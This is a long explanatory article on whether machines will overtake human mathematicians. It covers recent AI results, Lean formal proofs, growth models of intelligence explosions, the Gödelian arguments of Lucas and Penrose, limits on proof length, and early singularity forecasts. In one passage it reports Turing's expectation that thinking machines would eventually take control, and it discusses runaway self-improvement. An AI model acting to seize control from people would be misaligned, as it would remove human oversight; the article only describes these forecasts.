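# Mathematicians on the singularity and the prospect of post-human mathematics

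## What a mathematical singularity would be

A mathematical singularity would be the point after which machines advance mathematics faster than humans can contribute to it or follow it. There is no agreed test for having passed that point, and people who use the phrase often mean different things by it. Mathematicians have argued since the 1950s over whether machines could outdo humans at producing advanced mathematics. Some have expected this to happen, and a few have expected it to happen suddenly. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle coined the term "post-human mathematics" for what computers might then create, possibly in forms that people cannot understand.

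For most of those decades the question made no difference to anyone's daily work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that François Charton, now at the company Axiom, began applying machine learning to mathematics in 2019. He and a handful of others chose problems whose answers they already knew, to test whether the method worked. But in mid-2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Fortune (2026) includes both in a run of results it describes as compounding rapidly. By September the mathematician Matt Baker was having trouble finishing a blog post on the subject because big news had interrupted him two weeks in a row, as he explains in *Some late-night thoughts on AI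 and the future of research in mathematics* (2026).

Sources disagree about how good AI already is at mathematics. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, states that AI systems have become better than the best human mathematicians at proving and validating results. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, grants that AI systems produce work at the level of PhD researchers but says they are nowhere near the level of experienced academic mathematicians. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to different comparisons, since Runge is talking about proving and checking results, while the essay is talking about everything a mathematician can do.

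### Proof, and proof that a machine can check

Most school mathematics problems have a number as the answer. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* explains that research mathematicians instead try to prove that statements are true or false. A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. A proof derives a statement from things already accepted, leaving no room for exceptions. Once a conjecture is proved, it is called a theorem.

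Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A person might prove it like this: an even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b; their sum is 2a + 2b, which is 2(a + b), and that is twice a whole number again. Any reader who remembers some algebra will nod. A formal proof is a proof in a precise logical language, in which each step is small enough to check mechanically. Spelled out in that spirit (though still in English), the same argument runs:

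1. Definition: a whole number n is even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k.
2. Assumption: m and n are even.
3. There is a whole number a with m = 2a. (From 1 and 2.)
4. There is a whole number b with n = 2b. (From 1 and 2.)
5. m + n = 2a + 2b. (Substitute 3 and 4.)
6. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). (Distributive law.)
7. a + b is a whole number. (Whole numbers add up to whole numbers.)
8. m + n = 2(a + b). (From 5 and 6.)
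9. m + n is even. (From 1, 7 and 8, with k = a + b.)

Checking a formal proof requires no insight. Each line either states an assumption or cites earlier lines and a rule, and a program called a proof assistant can confirm that the rule applies. The one that most mathematicians now use is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a bottleneck of trust, because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. Lean also lets people mark gaps in a proof openly. The first theorem in overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a beginner's introduction, is that 2 equals 2. In place of a proof it has the word "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning until someone supplies the proof.

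The software cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Suppose someone had carelessly allowed k in line 1 to be any fraction. Then 7 would be even (take k = 3.5), and so would every other number. The theorem would still be true and its proof would still pass, but it would no longer mean what anybody wanted. Franz Huschenbeth, who blogs as Huschi (2026), points out in *Autoproving* that a machine can certify that a formal proof fits a formal statement, but no formal proof can show that the statement fits the idea in someone's head.

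Somebody also had to invent the concept of "even". That is a trivial case of theory-building, which means inventing definitions, frameworks and questions rather than solving problems already posed. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis separates "official math", a deduction system running from axioms to theorems, from "secret math", the human side, which includes why people invented official math and the odd mental techniques they use to extend it. A proof assistant deals only with official math.

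### The singularity and the singularitarians

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is no longer well-behaved, typically because it becomes infinite, as 1/t does when t reaches zero. OpenAI's claim of September 2026 about a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, uses the word in this literal sense. The technological singularity is a metaphor for a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control and changes civilisation in ways that nobody can predict. Stanislaw Ulam used the metaphor in print in 1958, and Vernor Vinge later made the term popular. In 1965, I. J. Good proposed a mechanism he called an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to design better machines lead to runaway improvement.

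"Singularitarian" has two senses. Mark Potts, a writer in the Extropian circle of futurists, defined the word in 1991 as simply someone who believes the concept of a singularity. It later came to mean an activist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000 describes people who believe that the singularity is possible and would benefit the world, and who work towards it. A mathematician can believe in the singularity and still be horrified by efforts to bring it about. A mathematician can also expect machines to overtake human mathematicians without being a singularitarian in either sense, because a forecast about mathematics need not imply one about civilisation.

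### What the equations allow

The metaphor has some actual mathematics behind it. Let x be a measure of what machines can do, starting at x0, and let x′ be the rate at which x grows per year. The simplest kind of feedback is x′ = kx: the more there is, the faster it grows, in proportion. The solution is exponential, x = x0·e^(kt). With x0 = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, x doubles roughly every seven years and stands at about 22,000 after a century. That is a large number, but no year is special and x is never infinite. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" and also called the transition "one crazy exponential". Taken literally, the remarks are incompatible.)

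Now let the feedback be stronger, x′ = kx², so that doubling x quadruples the rate. Divide both sides by x² and integrate, and the result is 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, or

x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

The denominator shrinks steadily and, with the same x0 and k, reaches zero after ten years. The table compares this case with the exponential and with a weaker feedback in which the rate grows only with the square root of x.

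| Years | x′ = 0.1√x | x′ = 0.1x | x′ = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

All three are cases of x′ = kx^p. Growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1 and exponential if p is 1. If p is above 1, x becomes infinite in finite time, and that time is very sensitive to p. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.1, x becomes infinite after ten years if p is 2, a hundred if p is 1.1, and a thousand if p is 1.01.

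The philosopher Toby Ord works through these equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and he is not sure that anyone in the field expects the quantity to actually become infinite. The usual view is that such a curve might fit for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of capability, before some limit flattens it.

His more interesting objection is about time. In the table's last column, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes less than four days and the twentieth about five minutes. But improvement comes in rounds, in which someone or something designs a better system, trains it, and sets it to work on the next. If there is a shortest time that a round can take, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so x stays finite, though it may still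 grow faster than any exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts the length of a round at anything from seconds, for adjusting the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the machinery that makes chips. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can shrink towards zero length.

For mathematics, it is unclear to begin with what x should be. The number of theorems proved will not do, since a machine could endlessly prove trivial ones such as 2 + 2 is even and 2 + 4 is even. The share of some fixed list of open problems that machines have solved is more meaningful, but it cannot blow up because it stops at 100%. The average number of proofs between mistakes can blow up, but it will do so when the mistakes stop, even if nothing very dramatic has happened. Ord gives an example from chess, where the same progress by programs is roughly linear in Elo rating, the standard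 score, and exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The exponent is no better known. In the economic models that Ord discusses, which concern AI systems doing research on AI with a fixed stock of computers, the exponent is 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once (less than proportionally, because they duplicate each other's efforts), and β is the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the model reaches infinity in a finite time; if β is 0.9, the exponent is 0.8 and it never does. These values are invented for illustration, and no settled values exist for mathematics. A few years of data would not help much, because the first two columns of the table differ little even after a decade.

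It is not even obvious that the loop closes, because a theorem about prime numbers does not by itself make the next machine better at proving theorems. The best case for a loop is Huschenbeth's argument that Lean gives a system unlimited practice. The system attempts proofs, Lean checks them, and the system can learn from those that pass without needing anything from the outside world. This argument seems right, but it shows only that there is feedback and does not establish the value of p.

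A mathematical singularity, defined by what humans can contribute and follow, could occur without machines' output rising to infinity, or even rising at all. If machines produced a constant hundred sound papers a day and mathematicians could absorb only sixty, the backlog of unread papers would grow by forty a day indefinitely.

### Four claims, and how people feel about them

Predictions about machine mathematics tend to bundle together several claims that are better taken apart:

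1. Machines will surpass humans at solving problems that somebody has already posed.
2. Machines will surpass humans at all mathematical work, theory-building included.
3. The machines' progress will feed on itself.
4. Their results will become unintelligible to people.

A mathematician can expect machines to surpass people at solving posed problems without expecting them to take over the rest of mathematics. Yu Deng, a mathematician whom Understanding AI interviewed for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, expects people to supply new theories and ideas while AI handles the technical details, though he expects the meaning of "technical details" to widen as the machines improve. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, also separates proof from the rest of mathematics, but thinks machines could surpass people at both. *The Siren Call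 of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that he thought they might need only two years to become "better than us at proving stuff", and five to overtake people in every part of the subject.

Machines can surpass every human in a field without setting off self-feeding progress, as they have in Go. Huschenbeth used the term "Math Singularity" for a system that could prove any newly formalised statement within minutes or hours, an idea that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich traced back to a 2000 paper by Timothy Gowers. When Huschenbeth (2026), in *Discussion*, put the idea to Lean's users on their public forum, one replied that AI had long since passed humans at Go without coming anywhere near a "Go Singularity". Huschenbeth answered that the word describes the human point of view, since past a certain strength the best human player can no longer tell one program from a better one. The reply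 was that top players can, because newer programs are able to give them more handicap stones. Huschenbeth then conceded that the idea was more of a range than a definite point.

Results could be unintelligible in two ways. First, there may be too much to read. Bryna Kra, whom *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* also quotes, thinks solutions are already arriving faster than mathematicians can read them, let alone digest them, which means turning correct proofs into something people understand and can use. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao warned in a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that a scarcity of proofs could give way to an overload. Second, there may be proofs that nobody could understand given any amount of time. A formally checked proof of ten million lines, each as plain as the nine above, would establish a theorem beyond reasonable doubt but might still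 leave every human reader with no idea why it is true. Producing an unreadable proof doesn't require superior intelligence, since a simple program can do it by checking a billion cases, and a much more intelligent program might explain its proofs very well.

Whether this change would be good is a separate question from whether it will happen, and how mathematicians feel about it doesn't show whether their forecasts are sound. Those with the boldest forecasts are not always the most enthusiastic. Huschenbeth looks forward to a golden age of results. Tsimerman, whose forecast is much bolder, would support a total pause in AI development, though he doubts one will happen, and has joined OpenAI to work on safety. Between these two positions there is a good deal of regret. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) describes top mathematicians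 gathering at OpenAI's offices in early August to discuss what would be left for them to do.

### Two types of mathematical superintelligence

Kyler Siegel, a geometer at the University of Southern California, has given the most useful definition of the end state. Yang, Mulat and Chen (2026) summarise it in *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians*. A mathematical superintelligence is a machine that can do essentially any aspect of mathematics, research included, "in a substantively and unambiguously better way than any human being". That amounts to the claim about all mathematical work. (Usage is not uniform: Huschenbeth applies the same phrase to a system far more intelligent than any mathematician that still cannot crack the hardest famous problems.) Siegel then asks whether a human being adds anything to such a machine, and writes the two possible answers as inequalities:

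- Type 1: humans < AI < humans + AI
- Type 2: humans < AI = humans + AI

In a type 1 world, AI outperforms any mathematician working alone, but a mathematician working with AI outperforms AI alone. Siegel imagines people as something like project managers, who state a lemma roughly and get back a precise version with a rigorous proof, or who give high-level guidance and get back a finished paper. In a type 2 world, human guidance makes no difference, and AI carries out long research programmes with little or none of it. He places type 1 before type 2, and both after a first epoch in which AI only makes mathematicians more productive. In September 2025, Physics World sketched what the last stage might look like, with AI systems posing the questions, answering them, reviewing the papers and publishing them for other AI systems to read.

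The distinction matters because a person could sensibly predict that mathematicians will be surpassed but deny that they will become superfluous. One could test this by comparing a machine working alone with a machine working with mathematicians. If both were given a list of posed problems, one could simply count the solutions. If both did open-ended research, after a year they would have produced two different bodies of mathematics, and somebody would have to judge which was better. Siegel's inequalities presuppose a scale for that judgment, the same scale that was missing when we tried to define x.

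## What logic says about the limits of human and machine proof, 1931 to 1996

A mathematical superintelligence would have to do essentially everything that mathematicians do. Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that no machine could do all of it, because of a theorem in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Most logicians think the argument fails. Logic also sets limits on the lengths of proofs and on how quickly anyone can find them, and these limits have more to do with how mathematicians spend their time.

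### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for writing formal proofs. Suppose that a formal system F includes the arithmetic of whole numbers and is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that F can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. Either that statement or its negation is true, so at least one truth of arithmetic has no proof in F. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency for one half of the theorem, but J. Barkley Rosser later managed without it.

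Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, which turned claims about what F can prove into claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "no number is the code of a proof of G in F". If F proved G, that proof would have a code number, and F, which can carry out any finite check, would also prove that such a number exists. This contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, and since this is what G means, G is true. A computer can check that any particular number is not the code of a proof of G, but F cannot prove that this holds for every number.

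Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has a new unprovable statement of the same kind. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the first theorem that minds cannot be machines. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

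1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, because it has only finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many initial assumptions.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

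Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines, since another machine could get the answer right. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once. He pictured a game in which his opponent names a particular machine as a model of the mind, and he points to a truth that the machine cannot prove. The opponent can add that truth to the machine, or even add a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever, but the result is still a particular machine with its own Gödel sentence.

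That reply seems fair, and the trouble is with the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too, and ordinary arithmetic is enough to do so, as the logician Solomon Feferman points out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). To conclude that G is true, somebody has to know that F is consistent. The machine cannot prove its own consistency, but a person looking at its program may not be able to either.

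For example, a formal system could consist of ordinary arithmetic plus one rule: anyone who finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes may write down 0 = 1. This counts as a formal system because a computer can check whether someone has applied the rule correctly. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the new system is consistent exactly when no such even number exists, that is, when Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true. Nobody had proved the conjecture when Lucas wrote, so he could have written down the system's Gödel sentence but could not have seen that it was true without first settling the conjecture. This system is only one rule longer than arithmetic, whereas a program that reproduced a mathematician's thinking would presumably be enormous.

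The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the "if" objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument, published by Ernest Nagel and James Newman in 1956. Peter Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) gives the history. Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves everything, so there are no truths it cannot prove. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency without a formal proof.

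Even if Lucas is right about minds, he still needs to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine matched his mind, as his opponent claims, it would be consistent because he is. But Lucas denies that it matches his mind, so he can't use this argument to conclude that the machine is consistent. In the review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, Putnam (1995) describes the slip as confusing the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the extremely complicated statement that Gödel's theorem would produce from a complete formal description of those methods. A person could be confident of the first and have no idea whether the second was true.

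Even if the argument worked, it would make very little difference to research. Lucas conceded that a machine might do better than people in nearly all respects, and he called the question that defeats it "rather niggling, even trivial". Such a machine could prove every theorem in this year's journals and still fail to prove its own Gödel sentence, which would not be worth publishing. In Siegel's terms, the world would stay at type 1 forever because a human could always give the machine one more truth, but the human would contribute very little. Feferman notes that most everyday mathematics fits into fairly weak formal systems, so mathematicians rarely run into the limits of the strong ones. The logician Stanisław Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, likewise thought that the theorem had very little bearing on the practice of mathematics or computing.

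### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that the mind can never solve. He allowed that both might be true.

Gödel used "the mind" to mean an idealised mind that has unlimited time and makes no mistakes. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that such a mind could ever prove, and that these are all true. The machine is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true but the machine never produces it. The idealised mind can't prove that sentence either, because the machine produces every arithmetical statement the mind can prove. So if the first alternative is false, the second is true.

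Gödel believed the first alternative but didn't think he could prove it. Wilfried Sieg reports that Gödel was already claiming in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. In a passage from the lecture quoted in *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he leaves open the possibility that the mind is equivalent to a finite machine that cannot completely understand how it works. In that case, a mathematician could be a machine and have a Gödel sentence without being able to find it.

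Koellner spells out principles for truth, provability in a formal system and provability by an idealised mind, and reports that Gödel's disjunction follows from them. He also cites results of William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson which show that the first alternative alone does not follow from them. Koellner's principles seem to include everything that Lucas and his allies assume. If they do, any argument for the first alternative from those assumptions will fail, not only Lucas's.

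Not everyone accepts even the disjunction. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports a consensus that Gödel's argument for it is definitive, but Arnon Avron (2020) doubts that this consensus exists and lists half a dozen critics. One of them, George Boolos, thought it was not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. His worry seems reasonable, because no actual mathematician has unlimited time and it is unclear what an idealised one would be like.

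### Penrose and the critics of 1995

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He added that mathematicians accept a proof because they can break it down into simple, obvious steps, not because they follow obscure rules that they could never understand. Mathematicians do accept proofs because they can break them down this way, but a program far too complicated for anyone to understand could still produce proofs made of such steps.

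Penrose was more careful in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human mathematicians do not establish mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers thought this was probably correct but no threat to artificial intelligence, because mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

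Penrose found this far-fetched. He argued that if the algorithm consisted of axioms and rules, mathematicians would be able to see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, since they could hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Putnam objected that the algorithm might be a program as long as the New York telephone book. Anyone could write the rule "run this program and accept whatever it outputs", but nobody could tell by reading the program whether its outputs were always true. Chalmers made a similar point about neural networks, which cannot be broken down into axioms and rules. The objection is, if anything, easier to appreciate now that neural networks write proofs and nobody can tell from their billions of numerical weights which proofs will be right.

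In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) asked how such an algorithm could have come about. It would have to deal correctly with subtle questions of set theory, an ability that can't have helped our remote ancestors survive. This makes the algorithm seem less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Penrose himself said the possibility was not illogical.

He put more weight on a second argument, which he thought most of his critics had missed. In simplified form it runs:

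1. Suppose that the formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F".
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But on this supposition I have nothing to reason with except F′. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

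Penrose's argument avoids Lucas's mistake of requiring someone to inspect the formal system F and see that it is sound. Chalmers thought it much better than its predecessors, but he located the problem in the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". At Daryl McCullough's suggestion, he adapted a theorem of Martin Löb's and considered a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". A reasoner can work out that if it believed the sentence, it would be mistaken. So if it is sound, it does not believe the sentence, and the sentence is true. A reasoner who is certain of being sound will therefore conclude that the sentence is true, and so believe it and be mistaken. Certainty about its own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so Penrose was wrong to blame the assumption that human reasoning is computable.

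Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only when the reasoner can have beliefs about any subject. He restricted his argument to claims that a specified computation never stops, and imagined a reasoner that asserts such a claim exactly when it is true. This reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, because the sentence that caused the contradiction is not a claim of this kind. It also can't be a computer, since no computer could get all those claims right.

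The reply shows that a reasoner can trust itself in a restricted domain, but not that mathematicians are reasoners of that sort. For a computer program that includes arithmetic, the claim that it is sound about computations that never stop is equivalent to the claim that it is consistent, meaning that a search for a contradiction would never stop. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent program of this kind cannot prove either claim. So if mathematicians are programs, their trust in their own methods may be well founded, but it can't amount to a proof. Penrose needs it to be as good as a proof, and a defender of artificial intelligence has no reason to grant him that.

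Putnam and Penrose also disagreed about mistakes. Mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves, and Putnam noted that a program imitating them would have to be able to withdraw earlier statements. Gödel's theorem in its usual form does not cover such programs. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was concerned with the ideal they aim at. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) narrowed this gap by proving a version of Gödel's disjunction for systems that may withdraw statements, provided that their output eventually settles down. But the result is still a disjunction, and its second alternative is that the system cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic.

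Feferman, one of the critics of Penrose's argument, thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but he said the argument did nothing to strengthen his conviction. He based his view on how mathematicians work rather than on Gödel's theorem. They find proofs through a mixture of insight, inspiration and rules of thumb, he argued, and do not go through all possible proofs in order. One reply is that a machine need not go through all possible proofs either.

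### How long a proof can be

If a statement has a proof, it would be useful to know how long the proof might be, given the statement's length. If every provable statement of 100 symbols had a proof of at most a million symbols, a machine could stop looking once it had checked everything up to that length.

No computable function gives such a limit. The argument works for first-order logic, the standard formal language built from words such as "not", "and", "for every" and "there is". Imagine that a computable function f did give a limit, so that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A machine could then decide whether any statement at all was provable:

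1. Count the symbols in the statement and call the number n.
2. Compute f(n).
3. List every string of at most f(n) symbols. There are finitely many.
4. Check each string to see whether it is a proof of the statement.
5. If one of them is, the statement is provable. If none is, it is not.

This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no such machine exists. *Gödel's Lost Letter* (2009) quotes his statement that "there can be no general process" for determining whether a given formula is provable. So there is no such f. The same argument works for any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic.

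It is easy to misread this result. Only finitely many statements have exactly 100 symbols, so among the provable ones there is one whose shortest proof is longest, and that proof has some definite length. But no program can take the number of symbols in a statement and return a length that is always sufficient. Try f(n) = 2^n, or a tower of a thousand exponentials. For infinitely many lengths n, some provable statement of n symbols has no proof as short as f(n). (David Ruelle later appealed to very long proofs in his account of post-human mathematics.)

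Long proofs can sometimes be shortened, however, by assuming more. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. He considered a sequence of increasingly strong systems, starting with the arithmetic of whole numbers, then adding sets of whole numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, some theorems provable in both a weaker and a stronger system have a proof of some length n in the stronger one, while their shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(n).

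In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a simple argument that shows how this is possible. Let A be a statement that F cannot prove, such as its Gödel sentence, and let F+ be F with A as an extra axiom. For any statement S, F+ has a very short proof of "A or S", because it follows immediately from the axiom A. F lacks that axiom, so proving "A or S" in F requires showing that S follows if A is false, which may be extremely hard. Suppose that a computable function limited the length of the shortest proof in F, given the length of the proof in F+. A machine could then search all the proofs up to that limit and decide, for every S, whether S follows in F from the falsity of A. But F together with "A is false" is another consistent system that includes arithmetic, and no machine can decide what follows in such a system. So no such limit exists, and for some S the proof in F is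 astronomically long even though the proof in F+ takes two lines.

Good axioms are therefore valuable. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, Gödel thought the human mind differs from a Turing machine in its ability to come up with new axioms and develop new theories. But a machine that adopts A gets the same two-line proof as a person who adopts it. Having a good reason to believe A is the hard part, and none of these theorems shows that only people can have one.

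### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

On 20 March 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had cancer and died the following year. The blog post *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006) reprints a translation of the letter. Gödel asked a question about machines and proofs that nobody seems to have asked so precisely before.

Gödel pointed out that it is easy to build a machine that takes a formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof of length n, because the machine can try every string of n symbols. The number of steps depends on the formula, and φ(n) is the number needed in the worst case. Gödel wanted to know how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine. He knew that it must grow at least in proportion to n.

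In the translation *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) argues that if φ(n) grew only like n or n², machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, except for formulating the axioms. A mathematician would choose n so large that there would be no point in thinking about a problem whose shortest proof was longer, then have the machine search for a proof up to that length. This doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem, because a failed search would show only that the statement has no proof within that length, not that it has no proof at all.

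Trying every possible proof of length n takes far longer than a method that needs only n² steps. Suppose that proofs are strings of zeros and ones and that a machine does a billion steps a second. For n = 100 there are 2^100 strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At one step per string, trying them all would take about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The n² method would need 10,000 steps, or 10 microseconds. A string of 100 zeros and ones can encode only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, so trying everything is hopeless even for very short proofs. For a proof of a million zeros and ones, about the length of a long research paper, n² steps would take 17 minutes.

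Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. Mathematicians had already found shortcuts of a similar size for other finite problems, and he asked whether there was one for testing whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a provably fast method in the early 2000s. The letter came to light only in the late 1980s, after computer scientists had independently arrived at the same question as Gödel and named it P versus NP.

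They call it the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n^10. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution that fast. Finding a proof of at most n symbols is a typical NP problem, since a computer can check a proof quickly. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. So φ(n) can stay below some fixed power of n if and only if P = NP. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, thinks the letter can be seen as the first formulation of the problem.

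Even if P = NP, there might not be a machine that finds proofs as quickly as Gödel wanted. If the best machine needed n^10 steps to find a proof of length n, it would take about 3,000 years for n = 100. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP are different, in which case no machine can find every short proof quickly.

That would not stop machines from overtaking mathematicians. φ(n) concerns the worst formula, and neither a person nor a machine has to be fast on that one to do good research. If P and NP are different, people have no fast method that works for every formula either, unless their brains can do something that ordinary computers cannot efficiently imitate. The other limits apply to people and machines in much the same way. If a statement has no proof in F, neither can find one there, and a proof with more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe is too long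 for a computer to store or a person to read. Lucas and Penrose believed that people could get past one of these limits by seeing that Gödel sentences are true, but even they did not claim that this would help anyone prove ordinary theorems faster. Within the limits, speed and memory matter a great deal. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need almost four months to finish a formal proof of ten million lines.

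## Early predictions of machine mathematicians, 1951 to 1999

Turing proved that no machine can decide which formulas are provable, but he still expected machines to outdo people. Several other mathematicians agreed, and together they developed most of the idea now called the technological singularity. They wrote about intelligence and technology in general and said little about theorems. Other people made predictions about mathematics itself, and by the end of 1996 computers had helped to prove two conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove by hand.

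### Mathematicians and the idea of a singularity

Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk written for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He granted that, because of Gödel's theorem, any machine would fail on some questions that a mathematician could answer. But mathematicians make mistakes, and he thought this was unavoidable if they were sometimes to find an entirely new method. He thought a machine that learned from experience would make mistakes too, and might also come up with something new.

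Turing expected that machines, once they could think, would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and people should expect them to take control at some stage. He thought intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In mathematics, that roughly means digesting the machines' results. Turing gave no date and did not suggest that machines would design better machines.

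The word "singularity" comes from an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*, which recalled a conversation between the two friends about how technology and human life were changing ever faster, as if "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". It is unclear from Ulam's sentence which of them used the phrase, and the sentence doesn't mention computers or intelligence. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, as e^(1/z) does near zero. If either man meant the term that precisely, he was thinking more of unpredictability than of unlimited growth.

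According to Ulam, von Neumann also feared that people might lose interest in abstract science, and he regretted that by then nobody could have even a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. So no one person could follow all of mathematics even when humans were producing it. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was mixed. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were very accurate, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

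I. J. Good, who had a Cambridge doctorate in mathematics and had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied the mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already described an "explosion" that would begin once people set a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people still quote (most writers date the paper to 1965). It runs:

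1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human being could.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument holds through line 3, and if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it follows that the machine could design something better than itself. But "and so on" depends on what Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a proportionality thesis, which says that a more intelligent machine is always a proportionately better designer of intelligent machines. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But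 if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, no successor is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said.

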